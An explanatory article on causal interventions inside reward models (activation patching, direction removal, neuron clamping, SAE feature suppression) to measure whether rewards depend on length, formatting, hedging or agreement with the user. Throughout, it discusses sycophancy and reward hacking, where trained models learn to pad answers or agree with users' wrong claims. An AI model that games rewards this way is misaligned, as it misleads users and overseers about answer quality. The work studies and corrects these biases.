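# Intervening inside reward models to test whether scores depend on persuasiveness, length or sycophancy

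## What a reward model computes and why surface cues matter

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward, which stands in for how much a person would like the answer. Developers of AI assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its later answers score higher. They also use reward models to pick the best of several drafts and to filter training data. In all of these uses the reward model's mistakes carry over, so if it gives extra reward for something irrelevant, the language model will tend to produce more of it.

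Many of the known mistakes involve surface cues, which are properties of an answer that can change while its correctness stays the same, such as length, confident tone, formatting or agreement with the user. Researchers have documented for years that rewards correlate with these cues. A smaller and newer body of work changes the reward model's internal state while it scores an answer and measures whether the reward changes.

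### Training on pairs of answers

The training data consists of prompts, each with two answers and a record of which answer a person chose. Nobody supplies the rewards themselves. To get from choices to numbers, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which turns two rewards into the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

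Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 2.0 and B a reward of 0.5. The formula then gives the probability that the person chooses A as 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82. The Bradley-Terry loss, which training minimises, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.20. If the person chose B, it is 1.70, and the training step lowers r_A and raises r_B.

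The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 12.0 and 10.5 would have produced the same 0.82. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that preference comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to a constant shift, which can differ from prompt to prompt. Two answers to different questions may both receive a reward of 2.0 without being equally good, so the experiments on surface cues compare two answers to the same prompt, or the same answer before and after a change.

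### From text to a number

Most current reward models start as ordinary language models. Developers replace the part that predicts the next word with a much simpler part that outputs a score.

The network splits the prompt and the answer into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector of numbers, its hidden state. The text passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block brings in information from other tokens, a second block (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) transforms what is there, and both add their output to the hidden state. In a typical language model each token can draw only on the text before it, so the last token is the one place where information from the whole prompt and the whole answer can come together. The reward head, the last step of the reward model, takes the hidden state h at that token and computes

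r = w·h + b

where w is a fixed vector of weights and b a constant. With a toy hidden state of three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and w = (0.8, 0.3, 1.0) and b = 0.2, the reward is 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.0. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an openly available reward model that turns up in much of this research, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers. (Some models have more elaborate heads. ArmoRM, another open model, scores 19 separate objectives and weighs them differently depending on the prompt.)

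At the final step, the reward changes only when the final hidden state moves along w, so two final hidden states can differ a great deal and still get the same reward if their difference is at right angles to w. The final hidden state is also the sum of what every layer added, so the reward splits into a sum with one term per attention block and one per MLP. Most of the tools in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for looking inside reward models, are built on this split. The split makes a reward model easier to take apart than a language model, whose output is a probability for each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens.

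### How surface cues get into the reward

The Bradley-Terry loss has no term for correctness. A reward model can lower the loss by using any property of answers that correlates with people's choices, whether or not that property is the reason for those choices.

Length is the clearest example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) checked how often always picking the longer answer would match the recorded choice. It matched 55.7% of the time on WebGPT (long answers to general questions), 59.6% on a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange, and 63.1% on RLCD, a set of dialogues with machine-generated preferences. Under the formula, a reward model that could detect only which answer is longer would do best on WebGPT by giving the longer one about 0.23 more reward.

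Similar biases exist for formatting and vocabulary. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train the Skywork reward models. When only one of two answers used list-style structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

The evidence on agreement is less clear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer sided with the user in three large sets of human preferences. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one exceeded the share in which it was the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (crowdworkers' choices, collected by Anthropic), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public website) and 1.5 in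 Community Alignment (annotators in five countries). Ties were the most common outcome in all three. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right and the answer should have agreed. But where the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while in Community Alignment the gap was slightly negative.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that when a dataset is full of valid claims, it can reward agreement for good reason and still teach the model a general link between agreement and reward. This seems more plausible than the explanation that annotators just like flattery, which looks too strong. A reward model can learn a similar link between length and reward. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) describe length as a confounder because it is correlated with the qualities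 people value. They warn that a reward model that relies on length can look nearly perfect on held-out data and then fail on other text.

The strength of a bias in the data is also a poor guide to how strongly the trained model will depend on the cue. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, WebGPT had the mildest bias toward long answers, yet the reward model trained on it had the strongest correlation between length and reward, at 0.72, compared with 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD. They suggest that the model learned little from most examples and became confident mostly on those where length predicted the recorded choice. When they balanced the data by length, the correlation disappeared on WebGPT, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Balancing also removed examples, which may explain part of the drop. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing.

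In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that training a language model with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. That same year, Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred in the HH-RLHF dataset.

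*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer reward models, including the leader of a standard benchmark, and found that all five still depended on length, hedging phrases and agreement with the user. Several recent models now penalize length instead of rewarding it. Their developers curated the training data against verbosity, and the models sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A test for dependence on length therefore has to allow for a penalty as well as a bonus.

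### Three kinds of evidence

"The reward depends on length" can rest on quite different observations, and it helps to keep them apart.

The weakest evidence that a reward model's scores depend on length is a correlation between longer answers and higher rewards. This correlation is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because longer answers may also contain more correct steps, more examples or more caveats. A reward model that rewarded only thoroughness would show the same correlation.

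We can get better evidence by rewriting an answer to change one cue while keeping the content, then scoring both versions. Changing only the cue is difficult because a language model asked to add jargon will usually alter other things too. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a protocol called RATE, which rewrites the answer to add jargon, then rewrites the result to remove it. RATE compares these two rewritten texts, so the side effects of rewriting should be present in both. The four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges in their study favoured the more structured version in 89.5% of cases and the wordier one in 60.1%.

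Those percentages alone do not show that the reward models are wrong. The researchers also asked people to judge the same pairs. On structure, the reward models disagreed with the human majority only about 15% of the time, but on jargon and on vagueness they disagreed more than half the time. Experiments on a reward model alone cannot settle whether a dependence is a fault, even if they show that it exists.

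The third kind of evidence comes from an intervention, which changes the reward model's internal state while it scores a text. Rewriting a text changes the hidden states at nearly every token and layer, so a rewriting experiment can show that the reward responds to padding, but not where in the network the response arises. An intervention can keep the text fixed and change only one layer's output, one neuron or one direction in the space of hidden states. If the reward changes, that component carries at least part of the effect. An engineer who knows which component carries a length bonus can try to remove the bonus without retraining the model.

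Splitting the reward into one term per component, as described above, is an observation rather than an intervention, and it can misidentify which components affect the reward. Nadaf ranked the 64 attention and MLP blocks of the Skywork model by the size of their term in the sum, then ranked them again by how much the reward changed when he swapped each block's output for the one from a competing answer. The two rankings did not agree, with a mean rank correlation of −0.26 (and −0.03 for ArmoRM). On one pair of answers, the last MLP had the largest term, 5.6 units of reward, but swapping it did almost nothing, while swapping the first MLP moved the reward by about 30. He tested only one pair for each of three quality dimensions, so the exact correlations deserve little weight. Part of the contrast is also expected, since changing the first layer changes the input to every later one. Even so,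 the results show that a component's term in the sum can't be treated as its causal effect.

An intervention can show that a component affects the reward, but it does not establish what the component represents. A component that a researcher labels "length" may also carry information about completeness, which the reward should use. The intervention may also create an off-distribution hidden state that no ordinary text would produce, in which case the reward's response may reveal little about normal scoring. An unchanged reward does not prove that the component is irrelevant, because other components may have compensated for its removal.

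### When evaluators cannot check the answer

Researchers can check whether a reward model tracks correctness on arithmetic or trivia by comparing its scores with the known answers. They look inside the model for the harder cases, where evaluators cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing one.

Sharma and colleagues showed on a small scale how that happens. They gave crowdworkers pairs of answers to a user who held a misconception. One answer corrected the user with an explanation, and the other agreed persuasively. The workers, who were not allowed to look anything up, mostly chose the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

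Suppose evaluators judge 100 such pairs and pick the convincing wrong answer in 40. A reward model that tracked correctness perfectly would match 60 of the 100 labels, while one that tracked whatever evaluators find convincing would match all 100. The usual test score, agreement with held-out human labels, would therefore rank the worse model higher. On questions where the correct answer is also the convincing one, both models would score perfectly. More labels of the same kind would not help. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that many different reward functions fit the same preference data, however much of it there is.

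Researchers therefore want to know whether changing a reward model's internal state can show which of the two it tracks when test scores cannot. The experiments so far mostly use questions with known answers, as Fein and colleagues acknowledge of their own. Extending the results to answers that can't be checked requires a further argument.

Researchers have used five main interventions:

- Activation patching replaces part of the internal state for one answer with the corresponding part for another answer and measures the change in reward.
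- Removing a direction means finding a vector along which, say, length appears to vary, and subtracting the hidden state's component along it.
- Clamping holds a single neuron at a fixed value whatever the text.
- Suppressing features relies on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary, so that researchers can switch off one feature, such as one that responds to flattery, and leave the rest.
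- Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state, to see whether the reward rises or falls in step.

To isolate a cue with any of these methods, researchers need matched pairs of answers to the same prompt that differ in that cue but are equally correct.

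## Matched answers that change one cue and keep correctness fixed

Formatting is the easiest cue to change on its own, because a script can check that an edit removed only the markup. Length is harder, since extra words nearly always add some content. Agreement is harder still, because when a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question, any answer that agrees is also wrong, so no edit to the answer can change agreement without changing correctness. Researchers have built a different kind of comparison for each cue.

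### Formatting and length

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, built 500 pairs of chatbot answers that differ only in Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. They had the language model GPT-4.1 mini write a formatted answer and then remove the markup without rewording or adding anything. The prompts covered chat, reasoning, mathematics and code. A pattern check confirmed that one version in each pair contained valid Markdown and the other had none. The researchers also read 50 random pairs and found no change in content. With a sample of that size, up to 27 of the 500 pairs could still be faulty at the 95% confidence level, which is probably tolerable for estimating an average effect.

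Both answers in each of these pairs are equally correct, so the pairs can reveal a preference for Markdown but not whether the reward model still penalises errors after an intervention. To test that, Sun and colleagues used RM-Bench, a public benchmark that gives each prompt a better and a worse answer in several styles. Suppose correctness adds C to the reward, richer formatting adds F, and the two add up. The better answer then leads by C + F when it has the richer formatting (the Easy split), by C when both answers have the same formatting (Normal), and by C − F when the worse answer has the richer formatting (Hard). An intervention that removes only F should raise accuracy on Hard, lower it on Easy and leave Normal unchanged, so a drop on Easy is not by itself a sign of damage.

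To vary length, Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They ran a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on each problem over 100 trials, checked its answers, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The model then rewrote each correct solution to at least two or three times its length, adding explanation and context but keeping the same final answer. The rewrites averaged 477 words.

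Each problem therefore has three solutions: a concise correct one, an incorrect one of similar length, and a verbose correct one. Fein and colleagues counted how often a reward model scored each correct solution above the incorrect one. The incorrect solution is the same in both comparisons, so a reward model whose scores didn't depend on length should do equally well in both.

The triplets have two weaknesses. They omit the more worrying case, a verbose incorrect solution, so they cannot show whether padding helps a wrong solution as much as a right one. The method section also describes a correctness check on the original solutions but none on the rewrites. A language model that expands a calculation from 171 words to 477 could easily introduce a mistake. If the reward model lowered the score because of that mistake, it would appear to penalize length. Several recent reward models do seem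 to penalize length on this test, so it would be worth checking the rewrites for correctness.

### Hedging and agreement

Fein and colleagues used fixed templates for hedging. One answer is "The answer is" followed by an option, and the other puts "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the same words. The two answers differ only in the hedge, but people don't usually hedge real answers with one stock phrase at the start.

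To test agreement, researchers put the cue in the prompt by adding a line such as "I think the answer is 12" to the user's message. The candidate answers stay the same. The suggestion is right in some trials and wrong in others. Regressive sycophancy means agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, and progressive sycophancy means agreement with a right one.

Rewards are comparable only within a prompt, so the reward for "12" with the user's suggestion in the prompt can't be compared directly with the reward for "12" without it. But the gap between the right and wrong answers' rewards can be compared across the two prompts. Suppose the right answer scores 1.0 higher than the wrong one when the user makes no suggestion, and 0.4 lower when the user suggests the wrong one. The suggestion has then shifted the gap by 1.4 in favor of the wrong answer, regardless of how each reward changed.

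Fein and colleagues reported rates of agreement instead of reward differences. For regressive sycophancy, they kept only questions where the reward model scored the correct option highest when the user made no suggestion. Otherwise, a reward model that couldn't identify the correct answer and reasonably favored the user's suggestion would count as sycophantic. They reported progressive sycophancy separately for questions the reward model got right without a suggestion and questions it got wrong. These rates are not interchangeable, because a helpful suggestion can correct the reward model's choice only on questions it would otherwise get wrong.

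### The cue gap and the correctness gap

Two differences in reward are enough to describe most of these experiments:

cue gap = r(correct answer with the cue) − r(correct answer without the cue)

correctness gap = r(correct answer) − r(wrong answer), with the cue equal in both

An intervention that removes a dependence on length should shrink the cue gap for length and leave the correctness gap alone.

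Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, define the ideal reward as one that is statistically independent of any attribute that has no effect on true quality. That would be too strict across ordinary text, where better solutions may also tend to be longer. It makes more sense within a matched pair, where quality doesn't vary with length, and there it means a cue gap of zero.

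To connect the two gaps with interventions, it helps to borrow a distinction from causal inference, as Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, do. They pick out neurons whose activity correlates with a cue and treat them as one of the routes by which a text affects its reward. Let x₁ and x₂ be a prompt combined with each of two answers, m(x) the activity of the chosen neurons on text x, and m* a set of fixed values for those neurons. Then:

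total effect = r(x₁, m(x₁)) − r(x₂, m(x₂))

controlled direct effect = r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

The total effect is the ordinary difference in reward between two answers. The controlled direct effect is the difference that remains when the chosen neurons have the same values for both answers. For a concise and a verbose version of one solution, the total effect is the cue gap before the intervention and the controlled direct effect is the cue gap after it. If x₁ is a right answer and x₂ a wrong one, the same formulas give the correctness gap before and after the intervention.

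Shinoda and colleagues set m* to each neuron's median activity over 500 benchmark examples, which gave better benchmark scores than setting the neurons to zero or copying their activity for one answer into the other. Choosing by benchmark score is sensible for a practical tool, but it doesn't make the median the only correct value. The controlled direct effect can change with m* if the chosen neurons interact with the rest of the network.

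They present the result as the rewards two answers would get if the answers matched on the cues that bias the reward. Fixing the neurons does not fix the cues themselves, so this is true only if the chosen neurons carry all the information about those cues that reaches the reward, and nothing else.

### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. A reward model scores three solutions to one problem: a concise correct one, a verbose correct one and a verbose wrong one. The table gives their rewards before an intervention aimed at length, followed by three possible outcomes.

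| | Correct, concise | Correct, verbose | Wrong, verbose | Cue gap | Correctness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| After a selective edit | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| After a mixed edit | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| After uniform shrinkage | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.08 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

Before the intervention, the verbose wrong solution beats the concise correct one by 2.4 to 2.0. This is the failure that people worry about.

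The selective edit cuts the cue gap by 80%, from 1.0 to 0.2, and leaves the correctness gap at 0.6. The verbose wrong solution now scores 1.6, below the concise correct solution's 2.0. This suggests that the edited component carried most of the length bonus and little or none of the information that separates right from wrong, at least among verbose solutions.

The mixed edit cuts the cue gap by the same 80%, but it also halves the correctness gap. The verbose wrong solution still drops below the concise correct one, so the edit would look completely successful if we only counted correct rankings on that pair. Between the two verbose solutions, however, the correct one's lead shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this lowers the predicted chance that a person prefers the correct solution from 65% to 57%. The edited component evidently affected the response to correctness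 as well as to length. Whether the edit is still worthwhile depends on how often the reward model compares answers of similar length.

Uniform shrinkage multiplies every difference by 0.2. The cue gap again falls by 80%, but the order of the three solutions is unchanged, and the verbose wrong one still scores above the concise correct one. Dividing the reward head's weights by five would have the same effect on the differences, and it would not remove the length bias.

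So a fall in the cue gap means little unless the researcher also reports the correctness gap. A useful summary is the ratio of the cue gap to the correctness gap, which was 1.67 before the intervention, 0.33 after the selective edit, 0.67 after the mixed edit, and still 1.67 after uniform shrinkage. Large changes of scale also occur in practice. When Fein and colleagues removed a hedging direction from one of the Skywork models, the average margin by which it scored preferred answers above rejected ones on a general benchmark fell from 20.2 to 5.2, but its accuracy there barely changed.

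Fein and colleagues score their triplets by accuracy, which uniform shrinkage does not affect because accuracy depends only on which reward is higher. For the same reason, accuracy changes only when two answers swap ranks. A reward model could have a large length bonus that never shows up in accuracy because its correctness gap is even larger. That bonus might matter on harder questions, where the correctness gap is small.

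### Traces left by rewriting

When a language model rewrites an answer to change one cue, it also makes other changes, such as smoothing the phrasing or correcting a typo. The difference in reward between the rewrite and the original then includes the effect of those changes as well as the effect of the cue.

This is why the RATE protocol compares two rewrites with each other, which *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a double-rewrite correction. In an invented example, an answer gets a reward of 1.0, a padded rewrite gets 2.1, and a second rewrite that removes the padding gets 1.4. Comparing the padded version with the original puts the effect of padding at 1.1. Comparing the two rewrites puts it at 0.7 and attributes the other 0.4 to rewriting by the language model. The correction assumes that the traces of rewriting are much the same after one pass as after two. If each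 pass adds more polish or loses a little more content, some of the error remains.

He and colleagues use a different safeguard. A language model proposes an explanation for why one answer scored higher than another, for example that it opened with a direct summary. They then add that feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its reward, and remove it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its reward. If rewriting improved every answer regardless of the feature, explanations would tend to pass the adding test and fail the removal test. For one reward model, explanations from GPT-4o passed the adding test 45.6% of the time and both tests 35.6% of the time, so more than a fifth of those that passed the adding test failed the removal test. Traces left by rewriting may not account for all of these failures, since a feature can also matter in one answer and not in another.

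In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) make the correction inside the reward model. They train a small network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, on differences between hidden states, and reserve one coordinate for each of seven attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. An extra "artifact" coordinate is meant to absorb the changes common to all kinds of rewrites. They never use it to edit the reward, so in principle the traces of rewriting stay out of the length correction. For verbosity and emoji, they also subtract the change that a control rewrite produces. Leaving the artifact term out of training only slightly changed how well the other coordinates matched their attributes, but including it improved the edited reward models on all three benchmarks.

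Liu and colleagues trained the coordinates on rewrites and on measured differences between ordinary answers, such as differences in word count, and also tested the effect of leaving out each source. Without the ordinary answers, the average correlation between a coordinate and its attribute fell from 0.55 to 0.17. Without the rewrites, the share of rewrites that moved a coordinate in the expected direction fell from 0.99 to 0.75. The way rewriting changes length can therefore be a poor guide to how length varies among ordinary answers, which is a reason for caution about any direction derived only from synthetic pairs.

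Researchers can avoid the problem by using existing answers instead of rewriting them. Shinoda and colleagues sorted pairs from RewardBench, a public benchmark, by whether the better answer had more or less of each cue. For a test set called Arena-StyleConflict, Liu and colleagues selected 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had voted on. In each pair, the rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and had at least as much Markdown.

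Natural pairs contain no traces of rewriting, but their answers differ in many ways at once, and votes reflect preference rather than correctness. Suitable pairs can also be scarce. On pairs where the better answer had less bold text, Shinoda and colleagues report accuracy of either 66.67% or 100% for every reward model and method, which suggests the subset had perhaps three pairs.

### When the cue carries information

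Even a perfectly executed rewrite can change something that should affect the reward model's score. The instruction for the verbose GSM8K solutions was to add explanation and detail at each step, and a child stuck on the problem might well learn more from the longer version. Fein and colleagues ask only that verbosity alone not lead a reward model to prefer an incorrect solution, not that reward models ignore length everywhere.

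An intervention could remove the reward for useful explanation along with the reward for padding, and the two gaps would not reveal the mistake. Both versions of the solution reach the same final answer, so the correctness gap may not change, and the smaller cue gap would look like success. A better test would compare a solution containing 300 words of useful explanation with one that reaches the same length by repeating itself. Liu and colleagues partly do this by separating length from verbosity, which they define as unnecessary or repetitive detail.

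Hedging needs a different target. Fein and colleagues want a reward model that is competent on a task to rank four versions of an answer in this order: correct and direct, correct but hedged, wrong but hedged, wrong and direct. The cue gap for hedging should therefore be negative or zero for correct answers and positive or zero for wrong ones. Averaging over equal numbers of right and wrong answers could cancel these gaps and give the same result as a reward model that ignores hedging. Researchers therefore have to report the effect separately for right and wrong answers, as Fein and colleagues do.

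Their ranking is reasonable for questions with known answers, but it rates a hedge by whether the answer was correct. Someone with weak evidence has good reason to hedge even if the guess happens to be right, and the reward model cannot distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge when the template includes no reasoning.

### Why mathematics and multiple choice dominate

Math problems suit these experiments because solutions of very different lengths can reach the same number, which a program can check. Multiple-choice questions are also useful because they come with wrong answers already written. For PlausibleQA, a set of general questions, Fein and colleagues used the three most plausible wrong options for each question. They also chose datasets on which current reward models are reasonably accurate but not close to perfect, since near-perfect accuracy would hide any effect of the cue.

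These convenient answers are less useful for testing persuasiveness. An answer that consists of "The answer is" and an option contains no argument, so only its tone can persuade. The wrong GSM8K solutions do contain reasoning, but they are a small language model's ordinary mistakes, not attempts to persuade. A reward model might score both kinds of answer well and still give too high a score to a long, careful argument with one false premise. In advice, essays or policy analysis, correctness is also hard to separate from completeness and judgement. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended text.

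When no evaluator can check an answer, researchers can measure the cue gap but not the correctness gap. Removing the Markdown from a proposed proof doesn't change whether it is valid, so they can measure the cue gap without knowing if the proof is right. To measure the correctness gap, they would need to know which of two competing proofs is right. If an intervention then cut the cue gap by 80%, they couldn't tell from the rewards alone whether it had also weakened the reward model's response to errors.

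## Activation patching: swapping internal states between two answers

Activation patching copies internal states from the model's run on one answer into its run on the other, so the researcher doesn't need to find a direction or choose a fixed value. The technique is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

### The procedure

One answer is the target, whose score the researcher will disturb, and the other is the source.

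1. Run the reward model on the target answer and record the reward.
2. Run it on the source answer, record the reward, and store the output of every attention block and every MLP at every token.
3. Run the target answer again, but replace the output of one block with the stored output from the source run. All later layers recompute from the altered state.
4. Record how far the reward moved.
5. Undo the replacement and repeat with the next block.

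A model with 32 layers has 64 attention and MLP blocks, so a full sweep takes 66 runs for each pair.

Suppose a verbose answer gets a reward of 3.0 and a concise one gets 2.0. With one MLP's output swapped in from the concise answer, the verbose answer gets 2.3. The patch has removed 0.7 of a gap of 1.0. Researchers often report this as a normalised effect:

normalised effect = (r(target) − r(patched)) / (r(target) − r(source))

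The effect here is 0.7. A value of 0 means that the swap did not change the reward, and 1 means that it moved the reward all the way to the source's. The ratio can also fall outside that range. If the patched reward were 1.5, below both answers' rewards, the effect would be 1.5. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read bar charts, uses the same kind of ratio and does not clip it.

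The ratio is a bad choice when the two rewards are close. If a reward model gives the two answers in a matched pair 2.00 and 2.02, a stray change of 0.1 in the reward becomes a normalised effect of 5. For pairs with a small cue gap, it is safer to report the effect in raw units of reward.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Nadaf's reward-lens library offers three modes of patching. Noising runs the model on the preferred answer but replaces one block's output with that block's output from the rejected answer. If the reward drops, the preferred answer needed the original output for its higher reward. Denoising runs the model on the rejected answer and inserts one block's output from the preferred answer, to test whether that output is enough to raise the reward. Zero ablation replaces the block's output with zeros, which requires no second answer but creates a state that no ordinary text would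 produce.

Noising and denoising the same block can give different results. Suppose a reward model adds 1.0 for a confident tone, but only when block A detects assertive wording and block B detects an absence of hedges. Both blocks are necessary, so noising either one removes the whole bonus. Denoising only one in the hedged answer adds nothing, because the other block's signal is still missing. If either signal were enough, noising A would have no effect, because B would still trigger the bonus, while denoising A would add the full 1.0. A researcher who ran only the noising sweep would then conclude that neither block mattered.

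*Agentic Large Language Models* says patching supports "definitive causal claims". That is fair for the swap as a whole, because nothing else changed between the two runs, so the swap caused the change in reward. But the swap replaces everything the block computed about one answer with what it computed about the other. If the answers differ in length, tone and correctness, the result can't show which difference mattered. Matched pairs are therefore at least as important here as in experiments that only rewrite text.

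### Answers of different length

To swap states token by token, the researcher has to match each token in one answer to a token in the other, but answers of different lengths have no natural matching. The reward-lens library matches tokens by position and stops at the end of the shorter text. Copying the prompt's states changes nothing because the prompt is the same in both runs, so the whole effect comes from the answer tokens.

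If a prompt has 50 tokens, a concise answer has 100 and a verbose answer has 300, the full texts are 150 and 350 tokens long.

If the verbose answer is the source, the patch overwrites the block's output at all 150 positions of the concise answer. The last token of the concise answer receives the output from position 150 of the verbose run, a third of the way through the verbose answer. The patch doesn't copy the output from the end of the verbose answer, where the reward model has processed the whole text.

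If the concise answer is the source, the patch overwrites the first 150 positions of the verbose text and leaves the last 200 unchanged, including the last token. Patching either block in the final layer then has exactly zero effect, whatever that block does, because the reward head reads only the last token and no later attention block can carry a change there from earlier positions. Changes made in the layers just before the final one can reach the last token only through the few attention blocks that remain.

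This complicates a test of length dependence. If the reward model prefers the verbose answer, noising uses the concise one as its source and cannot detect anything in the final layer. Denoising can patch the last token, but only with a state from the middle of an argument, so the two modes no longer test the same thing in opposite directions.

Copying activations by position may be adequate for some comparisons, but it has a more basic problem as a test of length. The patched run keeps the target's number of tokens, so later attention blocks still process a text of the original length. Swapping an early block's output therefore changes much of the model's representation of the words but leaves the length the same, which is nearly the opposite of what a length test should do. Nadaf describes copying by position as the right choice for pairs that share a prompt, and leaves finer patching of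 token positions to future work.

Researchers studying language models have found ways to handle the mismatch in length. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copies a single hidden state from a worked solution into the last position of a run that answers directly, so the two texts can have any length. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) averages the hidden states within a summary and patches in the average.

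The nearest equivalent for a reward model would be to copy the hidden state at one answer's last token to the other answer's last token. Copying the whole state after the final layer would always give a normalised effect of 1, because that state is the reward head's only input. A useful experiment would find the layer at which the effect starts to rise and the blocks that produce the rise.

### What reward-lens found

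Nadaf compared each block's term in the reward sum (its linear component attribution) with its patching effect, using the noising mode on the first RewardBench pair for each quality dimension. The table breaks down the mean rank correlations by pair.

| Pair | Skywork: rank correlation | p | ArmoRM: rank correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | 0.0002 | −0.282 | 0.024 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.042 | +0.125 | 0.325 |
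| Safety | −0.067 | 0.598 | +0.075 | 0.556 |
| Mean | −0.256 | | −0.027 | |

If large terms identified the blocks with large effects, these correlations would be strongly positive, but none is above 0.13. The p-values treat the 64 blocks as the sample, so they don't show whether another pair would produce the same pattern, and one pair per dimension is too few to tell. The result also depends on the choice of statistic. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the rank correlation is +0.125, while an ordinary correlation of the sizes, which a single extreme block can dominate, is +0.42. The ArmoRM figures also use the average of its 19 objective directions, not the prompt-dependent mixture that produces its actual reward.

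The comparison uses far more data for the linear terms than for patching. Nadaf calculated the linear terms for 200 pairs per dimension. In every dimension and both models, the last MLP's term was among the ten largest for at least 192 of those pairs. Patching was much slower. A sweep of one pair took about 30 minutes on a single A100 graphics processor, so all 600 pairs would have taken about 300 hours per model.

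The contrast described earlier between the last and first MLPs comes from Skywork's helpfulness pair. The last MLP had a term of 5.60 but almost no patching effect, while the first had a patching effect of 30.31. The next two largest terms, 1.90 and 0.91, also belonged to late MLPs with patching effects near zero. After the first MLP, the largest patching effects were 11.53 for the second MLP and 6.09 for the first attention block.

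Nadaf's explanation is that parallel paths can compensate for a late MLP, whereas nothing downstream can make up for a damaged early layer. This can't be right for the last MLP, because only a normalisation step and the reward head come after it, so no other component can compensate. Replacing its output at one answer's last token with its output at the other's should change the reward by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two rewards, apart from the rescaling in the normalisation step.

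Patching the last MLP could still have a near-zero effect for two reasons. The MLP may add a similar amount to both answers' scores, in which case its term of 5.60 explains little about why one answer beats the other. Or the patch may never have reached the last token, which happens whenever the rejected answer is shorter. The library would then report zero for the last MLP even if that MLP produced the entire preference. Repeating the sweep with the last tokens aligned would show which explanation is right. Until someone does that, the near-zero effects in the late layers are weak evidence that those layers don't matter.

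### Large effects in the first layers

The 30.31 for the first MLP is also less informative than it looks. At that depth the network has combined little information across tokens, so the MLP's output at each position mostly reflects the word there. Swapping that output at every shared position gives the later layers much of the other answer's text. If a researcher also replaced the word vectors, the reward model would in effect be scoring the other answer, cut to the shared positions. The reward would then usually change a lot, whether the model had a strong length bias or none.

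Because the original word vectors remain, the later layers receive a mixture of two texts. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers on Skywork's 200 helpfulness pairs was 6.4. If the patched pair had a typical gap, the normalised effect was about 4.7, and the mixture scored about 24 units below the rejected answer. A swap that only transferred the rejected answer's qualities would have lowered the score by about 6.4, so most of the effect probably reflects the reward model's response to a garbled state.

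For the correctness pair, the largest effects on Skywork came from attention blocks in the middle of the network. They were 15.75 in the 12th of the 32 layers, 13.94 in the 10th and 13.03 in the 15th. Patching these blocks does not amount to replacing the input. But the effects are about three times the average correctness gap of 4.5, so the patches may still have produced garbled states. The results also come from one pair in a single-author preprint.

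Even with cleaner data, the two measures may disagree. A block's linear term includes only its direct contribution to the reward head. Patching also includes the block's effects through later layers, which make up most of an early block's influence.

### The gradient shortcut

A full sweep needs a run for every component, which becomes impractical for individual neurons or for the tens of thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how the output would respond to a small change at each point in the network. For each component, the estimate is

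estimated change in reward = g · δ

where δ is the source's activation minus the target's, and g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the target's activation. Despite the similar name, this is different from linear component attribution, because the gradient follows a component's influence through the later layers as well.

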